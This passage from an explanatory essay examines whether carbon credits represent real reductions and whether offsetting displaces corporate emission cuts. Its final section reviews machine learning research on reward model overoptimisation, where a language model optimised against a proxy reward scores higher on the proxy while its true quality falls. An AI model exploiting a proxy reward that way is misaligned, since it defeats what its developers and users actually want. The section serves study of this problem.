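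The 16% figure could be too low because the calculation counted findings of "no significant effect" as zero, and a study can miss a small effect. It could also be too high because the calculation leaves out permanence and double counting, and most of the underlying studies ignore leakage, all of which would tend to lower the share. Estimates for single projects are even less certain. Two research groups assessed the same 26 forest projects and got averages of 10.5% and 18.5%, and their scores for individual projects agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.4. Several of the researchers had also written some of the studies they were reviewing.

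Most past credits of these six types were probably not real, but buyers can't apply the 16% figure to every purchase. The University at Buffalo's credits came from destroying old refrigerant-type gases, which isn't among the 21 project types that Probst and colleagues searched for, so their figures give no direct evidence about those credits.

### The rainforest investigation and Verra's reply

The dispute over forest credits became public in January 2023, when three news organisations published a nine-month investigation. SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* reports that only a fraction of nearly 100 million credits had led to real reductions. According to the Guardian's article, as reposted by Desdemona Despair, only eight of 29 Verra-approved projects showed evidence of meaningful reductions in deforestation, and about 94% of the credits should not have been approved. One project had done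 80% better than it claimed.

The journalists relied on academic studies that compared each project with similar forest elsewhere. Verra replied that developers choose forests under acute local threat, so a forest that looks similar on a map may be in much less danger, and the comparison would then miss much of the project's benefit. In a longer review, Verra called two of the studies "patently unreliable". It also objected, in answers posted by ClimatePartner, that the Guardian had compared one study's results with developers' forecasts from before the projects began, which can differ from the number of credits eventually issued.

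One of the studies was still a preprint at the time. The Conversation's *‘Worthless’ forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change* (2023) reports that it later passed peer review and appeared in *Science*, by which time Verra's chief executive had stood down. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) argued in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that calculation errors had biased the study against finding any benefit, and that it had dismissed more than 100 projects based on evidence from 24. One of these critics sat on an advisory group for Verra's standard, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

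Two studies from 2026 tested the objections. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and compared them with the figures Verra had used to issue credits, which addresses the objection about forecasts. Within the project areas, a widely used global satellite map detected at least as much deforestation as the developers' own maps, although critics had said that the global maps used in academic studies detect less.

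The main problem was the baselines. Developers forecast deforestation from "reference areas" they chose, which were easier to reach and less forested than the projects. Forests near people and roads tend to disappear faster, so this choice inflated the forecasts. In one Peruvian case, the reference area was on average 13.8 hours' travel from healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, and the project was 25.5 hours. The modelling that turned past losses into forecasts probably added more to the excess than the choice of reference areas did, though Swinfield and colleagues could separate the causes for only 17 projects and stress the uncertainty.

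They found that 36 of the 44 projects had slowed deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Overall, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported. Without the nine largest issuers, the figure drops to about four times. So most projects can have done some good even though most of their credits did not represent avoided deforestation. Julia Jones, one of the researchers, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that a project with bad credits is not necessarily a bad project.

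Verra's main objection, about hidden local threats, is harder to test because no one can measure a factor that is missing from the data. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) used a method from the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. When a sceptical statistician suggested that a genetic trait might cause both, others calculated that the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain their ninefold risk of lung cancer.

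For forests, accessibility is the strongest factor that researchers can measure. Of 23 projects, five had achieved at least what they claimed. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would raise that number to ten, one twice as strong to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. Nobody has identified a factor that strong. Verra could therefore be right about particular projects, but not about those with the largest excess, which fall short of their claims even under the most extreme assumption.

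A third assessment, published in *Science* in October 2025, covered 52 projects. iDiv, a German biodiversity centre that took part, reports that only about 35 million of up to 228 million credits probably represented real reductions. This evidence partly overlaps with the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, which includes the assessment among its six evaluations and involved researchers from the earlier studies. Still, the conclusion has held up across several methods and against the most specific objections.

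Verra now requires forest baselines to be reassessed every six years instead of every ten, and has begun moving projects to baselines that use region-wide data. When researchers at Berkeley criticised its forest credits, Verra replied that the vast majority of their findings matched work it already had under way, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the old credits were sound.

### Paid to make waste gas

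The forest developers chose favourable forecasts, but some chemical plants went further and changed what they emitted. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the coolant HCFC-22. The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that issued credits for projects in developing countries, counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

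Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and produces waste gas equal to 1.5% of that. Destroying the 150 tonnes of waste gas earns the operator 1,755,000 credits. If the operator runs the plant less efficiently and the waste rate rises to 3%, the operator earns twice as many. At €10 a credit, the extra waste gas brings in about €17.5 million and costs less than €1.8 million to destroy. Unless the rules limit the waste rate, the operator makes more money by producing more waste gas.

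Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Their total HCFC-22 output also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. EIA (2010), an environmental campaign group, had noted that annual output at several plants matched the amount eligible for credits, whereas earlier output had been lower or more variable. The scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011) and later revised it. Most plants never used the new version because little demand for credits remained.

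The before-and-after comparison is even clearer in Russia, whose plants took part in Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for industrialised countries that left most of the oversight to the host government. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two projects adopted new monitoring plans in June 2011 that dropped the safeguards against extra waste, and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste gas at those plants rose abruptly to unprecedented levels in the second quarter of 2011. A third project never had safeguards. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that the waste rate for SF6, another very potent gas, rose from 2% to 16.9% at one plant.

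In a companion paper, Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66–79% of those issued for periods without safeguards. The auditor, Bureau Veritas Certification, did not object, even to reports that a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it generated. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss said that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts.

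The plants destroyed the extra gas, so it did little direct harm. The damage came from the buyers, who used the credits to justify their own emissions. In the example above, they could emit another 1,755,000 tonnes because the plants had destroyed gas that would not otherwise have existed.

Even so, HFC-23 comes out best in the table, and some economists think 68% is too harsh. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) studied 12 plants in China and Mexico and concluded that excess credits roughly equalled real reductions that earned no credit. Such reductions occur when a plant's emissions would have grown past its baseline, because it is then paid for only part of the gas it destroys. How much this offsets the gaming depends on how fast the plants would have grown without the scheme, which cannot be observed either.

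Credits for gas destruction and wind power fail in nearly opposite ways. A plant has no commercial reason to burn HFC-23 without credits, so the burning is almost certainly additional, but the operator controls how much gas there is to burn. A wind farm's output is easy to meter and hard to inflate, but the farm would probably have been built without credits. Stricter additionality tests would therefore not have stopped the Russian plants, and better metering would not fix the problem with wind credits.

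### What a $3 credit buys

A low share of real credits does not settle whether they are a bad buy, because they can also be very cheap. What matters for the climate is

cost per real tonne = price ÷ share real

Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes and offsets all of them at $3 each, for $300,000. If 16% of the credits are real, it has paid for 16,000 tonnes of reductions at $18.75 each. If it had spent the same money on its own boilers and vehicles at $120 a tonne, it would have cut 2,500 tonnes. The credits therefore cut more than six times as much per dollar, and they would still cut more unless the real share fell below 2.5%. But 84,000 tonnes of the company's emissions are not offset, so its claim to be carbon neutral is false.

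A company that cared about accuracy could buy 625,000 credits, which would cover the full 100,000 tonnes if 16% of them stood for real reductions. That would cost $1,875,000, still far less than the $12 million for cutting everything itself at $120 a tonne. But this works only if the average applies to the credits it buys. If they come from wind farms that would have been built anyway, buying more of them still offsets none of its emissions.

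A buyer who looks for the lowest price may well get worse credits than average. A developer who was going to build a wind farm anyway has no extra costs to recover and can sell credits at almost any price, whereas one who has to pay forest guards cannot. Choosing by price therefore tends to favour projects that didn't need the money. *Embracing imperfection*, an article on over-crediting, cites individual forest projects that rapidly cut emissions for as little as $1 a tonne, so a low price doesn't prove that a credit is bad, but the buyer needs to find out the reason for it.

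### Judging a particular credit

A buyer can start with the project type. Verra and Gold Standard, another registry, no longer accept new wind projects in most countries, but the newer Global Carbon Council does, so a registry's approval isn't enough to show that a credit stands for a real tonne. The buyer can then ask what share of the project's income comes from credits. If it is 2%, the project would probably have gone ahead without them. If credits are the only income, additionality is much more likely, and the buyer should check more carefully whether the seller could inflate the number of tonnes claimed.

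The best cookstove method that Probst and colleagues reviewed measures stove or fuel use with a meter instead of asking households how often they cook. Buyers of forest credits should find out who set the baseline and when. Under Verra's newer rules, the developer no longer chooses the reference area, and data providers with no financial stake in the result do the analysis. Swinfield and colleagues welcome this but point out that the baseline is still a forecast from past deforestation, and that such forecasts have been wrong by as much as 100%. A change of government or a new road can make them inaccurate.

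They would rather have registries wait and compare each project with similar unprotected forests over the same years, then issue credits for the difference. Registries already measure what happened inside a project before issuing credits, so this need not delay payment. The approach has begun to appear in rules for tree planting and forest management. Developers of avoided-deforestation projects would find it uncomfortable because they could no longer tell in advance how many credits they would receive, and the evidence so far suggests they would usually receive far fewer.

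Credits for removing carbon dioxide need these checks too. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets* reports that tree-planting and soil projects also store less carbon than estimated and would often have gone ahead without money from credits. Quality labels can help a buyer who has no time to read project documents, but they need some scrutiny too. West and colleagues mention that technical experts resigned from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets one of the main benchmarks, after controversial decisions to endorse methods for forest credits.

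## Judging whether the target displaces real cuts

A carbon credit that stands for a real tonne can still slow progress if its buyer would otherwise have cut a tonne of its own emissions. The main criticism of carbon neutrality as a target is that this happens routinely, because an organisation that focuses on its net emissions does less to cut those from its boilers, vehicles and factories. The multitask model makes this plausible but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Nobody can observe what the same organisation would have done without credits, so researchers compare organisations with one another, and their results depend heavily on which ones they compare.

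### Credits can slow cuts or speed them up

Kim, Li and Wu (2026), in *Carbon Offsets*, model a company whose reputation suffers for the tonnes left in its net emissions figure. The company can take a tonne off that figure by cutting emissions or buying a credit, and it chooses whichever costs less.

In a simplified version, the loss of reputation costs the company $40 a tonne and credits cost $4. The company could cut 10,000 tonnes at $3 each and another 10,000 at $30. Cutting the rest would cost $150 a tonne.

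| Situation | Tonnes cut | Remaining emissions |
|---|---|---|
| No credits on sale | 20,000 | Company accepts the loss of reputation |
| Credits at $4 | 10,000 | Company buys credits |
| No credits on sale, so company never sets a target | 0 | Company ignores them |

A comparison of the top two rows shows that credits displace the cuts that would have cost $30 a tonne. In general, they displace cuts that cost more than a credit but less than the loss of reputation. A bank whose cheapest cut costs $150 a tonne would make no cuts with or without credits, so credits displace nothing.

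The bottom row reverses the result. *Correlation or Causation?* (Lauer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that some companies might refuse to set a climate target unless they could use credits to meet it. For such a company, having to pay $4 for every remaining tonne is a reason to make the $3 cuts. The paper also describes companies with a fixed climate budget, where money spent on credits is no longer available for cuts. Other companies set a more ambitious target because credits are available, and in that case credits could lead to either more cuts or fewer.

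We therefore can't determine even the direction of the effect from theory. But credits are so cheap that companies have little reason to cut their own emissions. Kim and colleagues put the average cost of cutting a tonne of emissions internally at $159, about forty times the average price of a credit.

### Why buyers look better than non-buyers

Companies that buy credits often report faster cuts than companies that don't, and an opinion piece published by Trellis cites this in the buyers' favour. A 2023 study by Sylvera, which sells carbon credit ratings, compared the emissions of 102 large companies from 2013 to 2021, half of which had bought credits. The buyers cut their Scope 1 and 2 emissions by an average of 6.2% a year and the others by 3.4%. Over eight years, those rates compound to cuts of 40% and 24%.

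These figures don't show that credits helped, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose banks cut their emissions by 8% a year and cement makers by 2%, whether or not they buy credits. If banks make up 70% of the buyers but only 30% of the non-buyers, and cement makers make up the rest, the buyers will average cuts of 6.2% a year and the non-buyers 3.8%. That gap is nearly as wide as the one Sylvera found, even though credits had no effect. Sylvera's figures may reflect this kind of selection, since its fastest cuts were in financial services.

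Lauer and colleagues list several more specific weaknesses. The gap narrowed when Sylvera left out airlines, whose emissions collapsed during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to credits. Sylvera used market-based electricity figures where companies had not published location-based ones. Companies that buy credits may well buy renewable energy certificates too, which would make their emissions appear to fall faster. Sylvera also did not test whether a few unusual companies could have produced the gap.

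A larger study by the financial data company MSCI covered 2,665 companies from 2017 to 2022. The median cut was 3.6% a year among substantial users of credits and 1.5% among non-users. The difference appeared in every region but was not statistically significant in several industries, including energy, utilities and real estate. Among 15 categories of Scope 3 emissions, users cut faster only in business travel.

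A bigger sample makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Companies that offset also tend to have climate targets, customers who want green products and more staff working on the environment, all of which could lead to faster cuts. Carbon Market Watch, a frequent critic of offsetting, commissioned and paid for Lauer and colleagues' review, but the review doesn't conclude that credits delay cuts. It found no study that had established cause and effect in either direction.

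### Large companies that spend little on credits

Stolz and Probst (2025) made a more careful comparison in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*. They studied 89 multinationals: 39 oil and gas companies, 27 airlines and 23 carmakers. Together these companies retired about a quarter of all credits retired worldwide in 2022.

Among the 78 companies with usable data, those that retired more credits did not cut Scope 1 emissions significantly more or less than the others over roughly five years, after allowing for revenue, industry and continent. Nor did they have significantly stronger or weaker targets for the years to 2050.

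Stolz and Probst think most of these companies spend too little on credits to displace real cuts. Relative to its size, easyJet spent the most, the equivalent of 2.7% of its capital expenditure, followed by Delta Air Lines at 1.8%. For Shell the figure was at most 0.25%. Many companies also pass the cost to customers, for example by letting airline passengers choose to offset a flight when they book. Even easyJet spent nearly ten times as much on the allowances that European emissions trading schemes required it to buy as it did on credits.

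With only 78 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also compares different companies over a single period, so a lasting difference between them, such as a chief executive who cares about the climate, could hide an effect of the credits. The spending figures are more persuasive, because if a company spends a quarter of one per cent of its investment budget on credits, moving that money to its own operations would not change much. But the figures only address whether credits use up money, and buying cheap credits could still remove the pressure to make expensive cuts.

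### Companies that stopped offsetting after 2023

In January 2023 the rainforest investigation suddenly damaged the reputation of credits, and some companies stopped using them. *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) compared companies that retired credits in 2022 and then stopped with those that continued. This is a better test than comparing buyers with non-buyers, because all of the companies had been offsetting.

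The researchers looked at how each company's emissions changed, using data from 2017 to 2024. Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 76 at companies that stopped and from 100 to 94 at companies that continued. The relative fall is

1 − 76 ÷ 94 ≈ 19%

The estimated fall in Scope 1 emissions, after allowing for revenue, assets, profitability and debt, has a margin of error that puts it between about 6% and 30%. Before 2023 the two groups' emissions had moved in parallel, so the companies that stopped were not already cutting faster.

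They could still have been about to. A company that has ordered cleaner equipment may decide that it no longer needs credits, in which case the planned cut led it to stop offsetting and not the other way round. To deal with this, Panizza and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes companies towards a decision but should have no other connection with the outcome. They chose the kind of credits that each company had retired in 2022. Forest credits lost about 37% of their price after the investigation, while credits from the Clean Development Mechanism barely moved. Companies that had relied on the discredited types had more reason to stop. For each company, the researchers calculated

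exposure = sum over credit types of (share of the company's 2022 credits × fall in price)

They measured the fall in each credit type's price relative to the whole market on a logarithmic scale, and recorded zero if the relative price had not fallen. If 80% of a company's credits were of a type whose relative price fell by 0.4 on this scale, or about a third, and the rest were unaffected, its exposure was 0.32. The researchers estimated that such a company was 17 percentage points more likely to stop offsetting than one with no exposure.

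The method then compares the emissions of more and less exposed companies. If a company's choice between forest and wind credits in 2022 was unrelated to its plans for its factories, any later difference in emissions should come from the decision to stop offsetting. Under this assumption, stopping reduced Scope 1 emissions by nearly 60% when the influence of companies with extreme changes is limited, and by about 70% when it isn't.

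Panizza and colleagues interpret the result as moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel free to do less afterwards. A company that has paid for credits may feel, or expect others to feel, that it has done its part. Their data can't distinguish this from the cost calculation in the table above, in which the company simply buys whatever is cheapest.

### Is a 60% cut believable?

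The estimate of nearly 60% applies only to companies that the scandal pushed out of the market. These companies may have relied on credits more than most, so the effect on them could be larger than the 19% average. But 60% is hard to accept for several reasons.

The number of credits involved is small. The median company that gave up credits had retired 1,257 of them in 2022 and emitted 38,100 tonnes directly. The two medians may come from different companies, so they only give an idea of scale. At about $10 each, the credits cost roughly $13,000. To replace them with its own cuts, a company would need to save 1,257 tonnes, or about 3% of its direct emissions. A 19% cut would save nearly six times that, and a 60% cut about 18 times. Giving up credits might lead a company to rethink its whole climate strategy, but the lost credits alone can't account for cuts of this size.

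The method also magnifies small differences. Among the more exposed half of the companies, 20.6% stopped offsetting, compared with 12.9% of the less exposed half. Roughly speaking, the calculation is

effect of stopping = difference in emissions ÷ difference in the share that stopped

If the more exposed half's emissions were only about 7% lower, the estimate on a logarithmic scale would be −0.07 ÷ 0.076 ≈ −0.92, which corresponds to a 60% cut. This is only an illustration, because the researchers used the full range of exposure instead of two halves. But it shows that the estimate could be far too high if exposure had even a slight effect on emissions in any other way.

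A company caught with discredited forest credits might also cut emissions to repair its reputation while switching to better credits. Panizza and colleagues' theory similarly predicts that some exposed companies will buy fewer credits and spend more on cuts without leaving the market. Their method would attribute those cuts to the companies that stopped buying credits.

Some of the fall may also reflect emissions that moved outside the count. The researchers found no significant difference in Scope 2 or Scope 3 emissions, and essentially no difference in the total. Errors in the Scope 3 figures could be hiding the effect of a real Scope 1 cut on the total, but the same results would appear if some companies had sold plants or handed work to suppliers. Controlling for revenue and assets only partly addresses this, because a dirty plant can produce a much larger share of a company's emissions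 than of its assets.

The researchers also looked at companies that reduced their use of credits by at least 70% but did not stop. Their emissions fell by 8% relative to companies that continued, a difference that was not statistically significant. Panizza and colleagues conclude that stopping altogether is what matters. This conclusion is too confident, because the margin of error around the 8% estimate runs from a 24% fall to an 11% rise, which includes the 19% fall found for companies that stopped.

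The 19% figure is safer to rely on, though companies' existing plans may explain some of it. The study gives good reason to think that credits slow emissions cuts at some companies, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Which companies choose credits

Kim and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which companies came under more pressure to look green. At the end of 2018, Sustainalytics, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance matters, changed its method. The change moved the average company about 20 percentiles up or down its industry's ranking, although the companies had not changed. Those that dropped lost some institutional investors and had a reason to improve their standing.

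The downgraded companies responded by offsetting an extra 24–25% of their 2018 direct emissions, compared with companies that Sustainalytics had not downgraded. Where cutting emissions was expensive, the increase was 41–57%. Companies with cheaper options cut their own emissions instead. This fits the simple model, in which companies compare the price of a credit with the cost of a cut.

Companies' responses to a downgrade also depended on their governance. Those without a board committee for environmental and social matters, or similar oversight, offset an extra 16–18% of their emissions after a downgrade, but became no more likely to use credits rated by BeZero, a specialist rating agency. Companies with such oversight did not offset more, but the credits they used were more likely to have a BeZero rating. Downgraded companies that used unrated credits still recovered their rankings and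 investors, much like companies that had cut their own emissions. Kim and colleagues estimate that the extra credits cost the average poorly governed company about $43,000.

About 70% of the credits in the data were priced under $4, and about 45% under $2. These prices date from February 2024, after the market had fallen, so some buyers probably paid more. BeZero had rated only about 17% of the projects, so an unrated credit isn't necessarily a bad one. Still, a company probably couldn't improve its ranking so cheaply if investors and rating agencies were checking the credits it had bought.

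The heaviest emitters, in oil and gas, utilities and transport, offset almost none of their direct emissions, whereas banks and other financial companies retired nearly one credit for every tonne they emitted directly. After a downgrade, fossil fuel and industrial companies tended to reduce their direct emissions, though Kim and colleagues can't rule out that some sold plants or moved emissions to suppliers.

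This limits how much harm credits can do by displacing cuts. The percentages above are averages across companies, so a bank that emits 2,000 tonnes counts as much as a steelmaker that emits 20 million. Credits could displace cuts at hundreds of banks and retailers without changing total emissions much.

### Which findings conflict

Sylvera found that companies buying credits cut emissions faster, while Panizza and colleagues found faster cuts among companies that gave up buying them. Both can be right, because Sylvera compared companies keen to cut emissions with less keen ones, while Panizza and colleagues compared companies that had all chosen to offset. Keen companies may buy credits and cut quickly, yet they might cut even faster if they could not buy credits.

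Stolz and Probst studied three industries in which cutting emissions is difficult. Only about 12% of the companies in Panizza and colleagues' sample were in such industries, while more than 40% were in services and finance. For that 12%, the instrumental variable was too weak to give a useful answer. The two studies therefore mostly cover different companies, and credits might have little effect at oil companies and a large one at retailers.

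Kim and colleagues' findings fit less well with those of Panizza and colleagues. If companies buy credits because their own cuts are expensive, they should have few cuts to make when they stop buying them, but Panizza and colleagues found large ones. The findings are compatible if many of those cuts were expensive only compared with a $4 credit, like the $30 cuts in the example. They are harder to reconcile if the cuts cost $159 a tonne, the average that companies reported. A company with the median emissions would have to spend more than $1 million to cut 19%, and it is unclear why it would do so after giving up $13,000 worth of credits.

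### Pledges with dates decades ahead

A target can also displace cuts by delaying them. A company that promises net zero by 2050 gets credit for the promise now, but most of the work may fall to later managers. In a sample of 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries, the number with a long-term net zero pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) examined what companies did in the first few years after pledging to reach net zero. Companies with better climate management were more likely to pledge, so the researchers matched each company that pledged with one that had not yet pledged but was similar in size, emissions, management, region and industry. They then followed both groups over time.

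Emissions were generally a little lower after a pledge, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. A smaller set of about 200 companies, with better data on emissions per unit of output, showed a larger decline. That set was too small for matching, so selection could explain some of the decline.

Companies that pledged made more progress than others on demanding management practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios or charging their own departments for carbon. Some of this progress began the year before the pledge, mainly among companies that pledged in 2021. On basic practices, such as publishing emissions, companies without a pledge caught up. Dietz and Hastreiter reported in a January draft that the improvements were clearest among early adopters, but in the April version that pattern depends on the measure.

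They conclude that the pledges are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". A pledge often seems to announce a change of direction that has already begun. Slow progress isn't proof of bad faith, since a company may sensibly wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy. But waiting adds to cumulative emissions even if the company eventually reaches zero.

The study compares having a pledge with not having one. Someone choosing a target would learn more from a comparison between a pledge for 2050 and a firm target for the next five years. A distant pledge could be slightly better than no pledge and still displace a nearer target that would have achieved more.

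Research on companies that revise their targets suggests how this could happen. *Do companies use long-term carbon targets to defer near-term action on emissions?*, from the Journal of Management Studies, describes a study of targets that companies reported between 2010 and 2019 to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. Companies often raised the percentage they promised to cut but moved the deadline further away. For example, a company might replace a target of cutting emissions by 30% between 2015 and 2025 with one of cutting them by 50% between 2015 and 2040. The new target sounds more ambitious, but it lowers the required pace from 3 percentage points a year to 2.

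Companies that changed their targets in this way increased their emissions significantly more in the near term. They may have eased their efforts after the revision, but a company whose emissions are already rising also has a reason to postpone its deadline. Media scrutiny made such revisions less common, while long-term institutional shareholders and shareholder resolutions on climate made them more common, perhaps by increasing the pressure to announce a larger target.

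This is compatible with Dietz and Hastreiter, who studied companies making a first long-term pledge, mostly after 2019, while the earlier study covered companies loosening existing targets. A minority of companies that use a distant date to delay cuts could easily go unnoticed in average results for all pledges.

Dietz and Hastreiter report that recent studies of targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative found limited average effects in the short term, although these targets require cuts within a few years and so should leave less room for delay. They also report that the companies adopting these targets already differed from others. Earlier research linked more demanding targets to larger cuts. The targets could have caused those cuts, or companies that already expect to make large cuts could be more willing to set demanding targets.

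### Signs of displacement in one organisation

An organisation's budget and the wording of its target may show whether credits are displacing its own cuts, which none of these averages shows. In 2020 Delta Air Lines committed $1 billion over ten years to climate measures, including both credits and its own cuts. Stolz and Probst found that it spent $284 million on credits in three years. If the budget was $100 million a year, that left $16 million over those three years for everything else. In September 2022 easyJet announced that it would stop large-scale offsetting and move the money to reducing emissions from its own operations. In both cases credits and cuts had drawn on the same money, though Delta later acknowledged that it would need a bigger budget to meet its targets.

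Shell, Eni and the Japanese oil and gas company Inpex all allow carbon credits to count towards some of their emission goals, so a retired credit can take the place of a cut. Stolz and Probst could find out how many credits Eni planned to use this way, but couldn't find the numbers for Shell or Inpex.

A reviewer can also ask for the list of projects that the organisation considered and postponed. The relevant projects cost more per tonne than a credit, but little enough that the organisation might have paid for them to meet its target without credits. At Duke, these would be projects that cost more than $17 per tonne, the price of its credits, and that the university had the money and staff to carry out. If Duke shelved them once it could announce neutrality, the credits probably displaced them. The credits don't seem to have displaced the new heating system, which Duke kept building.

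## How machine learning researchers measure the harm of optimising a proxy

Nobody can observe what cuts Duke would have made without credits, or how much any one university affects warming. Machine learning researchers have an easier task because they can optimise a proxy as hard as they like, measure a stand-in for the goal at every step, and repeat the experiment with one thing changed.

The proxy in these experiments is usually a reward signal, a number that a computer program receives for what it does. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different actions, and a training procedure makes the highly rewarded ones more frequent. In chess, the reward can be the result of the game, which is what the designer cares about. There is no such number for the helpfulness of an answer, so chatbot developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second program, the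 reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and the developers train the chatbot to score well. The reward model's score is a proxy for people's judgement, which is itself a proxy for how good the answer is.

### What happens to the attributes a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the model that Neth later borrowed, in which the proxy includes only some of the attributes that matter. Its example is a website that recommends content. The designer values the quality of users' engagement and the variety of content, as well as advertising revenue, which is easy to measure, and the community's well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

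A version with two attributes is enough to show the problem. Let x be revenue and y be well-being, both at least zero. The goal is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so x² + y² cannot exceed 100. The site starts with little revenue and high well-being, and the machine raises x as far as it can.

| Revenue x (proxy) | Well-being y | Goal x + y |
|---|---|---|
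| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The goal rises by a fifth and then drops below its starting point, while the proxy improves throughout. Raising revenue from 2 to 5 lowers well-being by only 1.14, but gaining the last 0.1 of revenue lowers it by 1.41.

In this model, every attribute the proxy doesn't count, including well-being, ends at its minimum. The proof applies however the machine searches, but it assumes that the proxy always rises with the attributes it counts and that the process settles at some final state.

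How bad the final state is depends on how low the uncounted attributes can fall. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, neither could fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would raise happiness only slightly, from 4.25 to 4.32, and the true value would be about −5.7. The second theorem shows that, under the condition Neth criticised, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an uncounted attribute can fall far enough.

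One proposed remedy is to hold the uncounted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in the goal. This works in theory, but the machine must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy, so that it always counts the attributes that currently add most to the goal for the resources they use. In the example, that means counting revenue until both attributes reach 7.07. The designer must notice when that happens, so this remedy works only if somebody reviews the proxy often enough to keep up with the machine's changes to the world. It also assumes that the machine wastes nothing.

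### The gold score rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

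They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n it is

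KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. The first curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2.

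| Answers to choose from, n | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. If there were more than about 24 million answers to choose from, the one with the best proxy score would on average be worse than one picked at random. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends down more gently, because log d grows slowly.

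Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards would be. Results for single questions are much less regular than the averages. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 of the language model's answers. Among 100 answers, the highest-scoring was a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model rated far lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly higher than the sponge.

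Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so gold scores fell less under optimisation. More training data also helped, though proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want,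 because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The general pattern has held up in newer systems. Some methods train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, when they used GPT-4's verdicts as the stand-in for the goal. Developers now also reward models using rubrics, checklists of what a good answer should contain. In an experiment on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower 360 steps later, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%.

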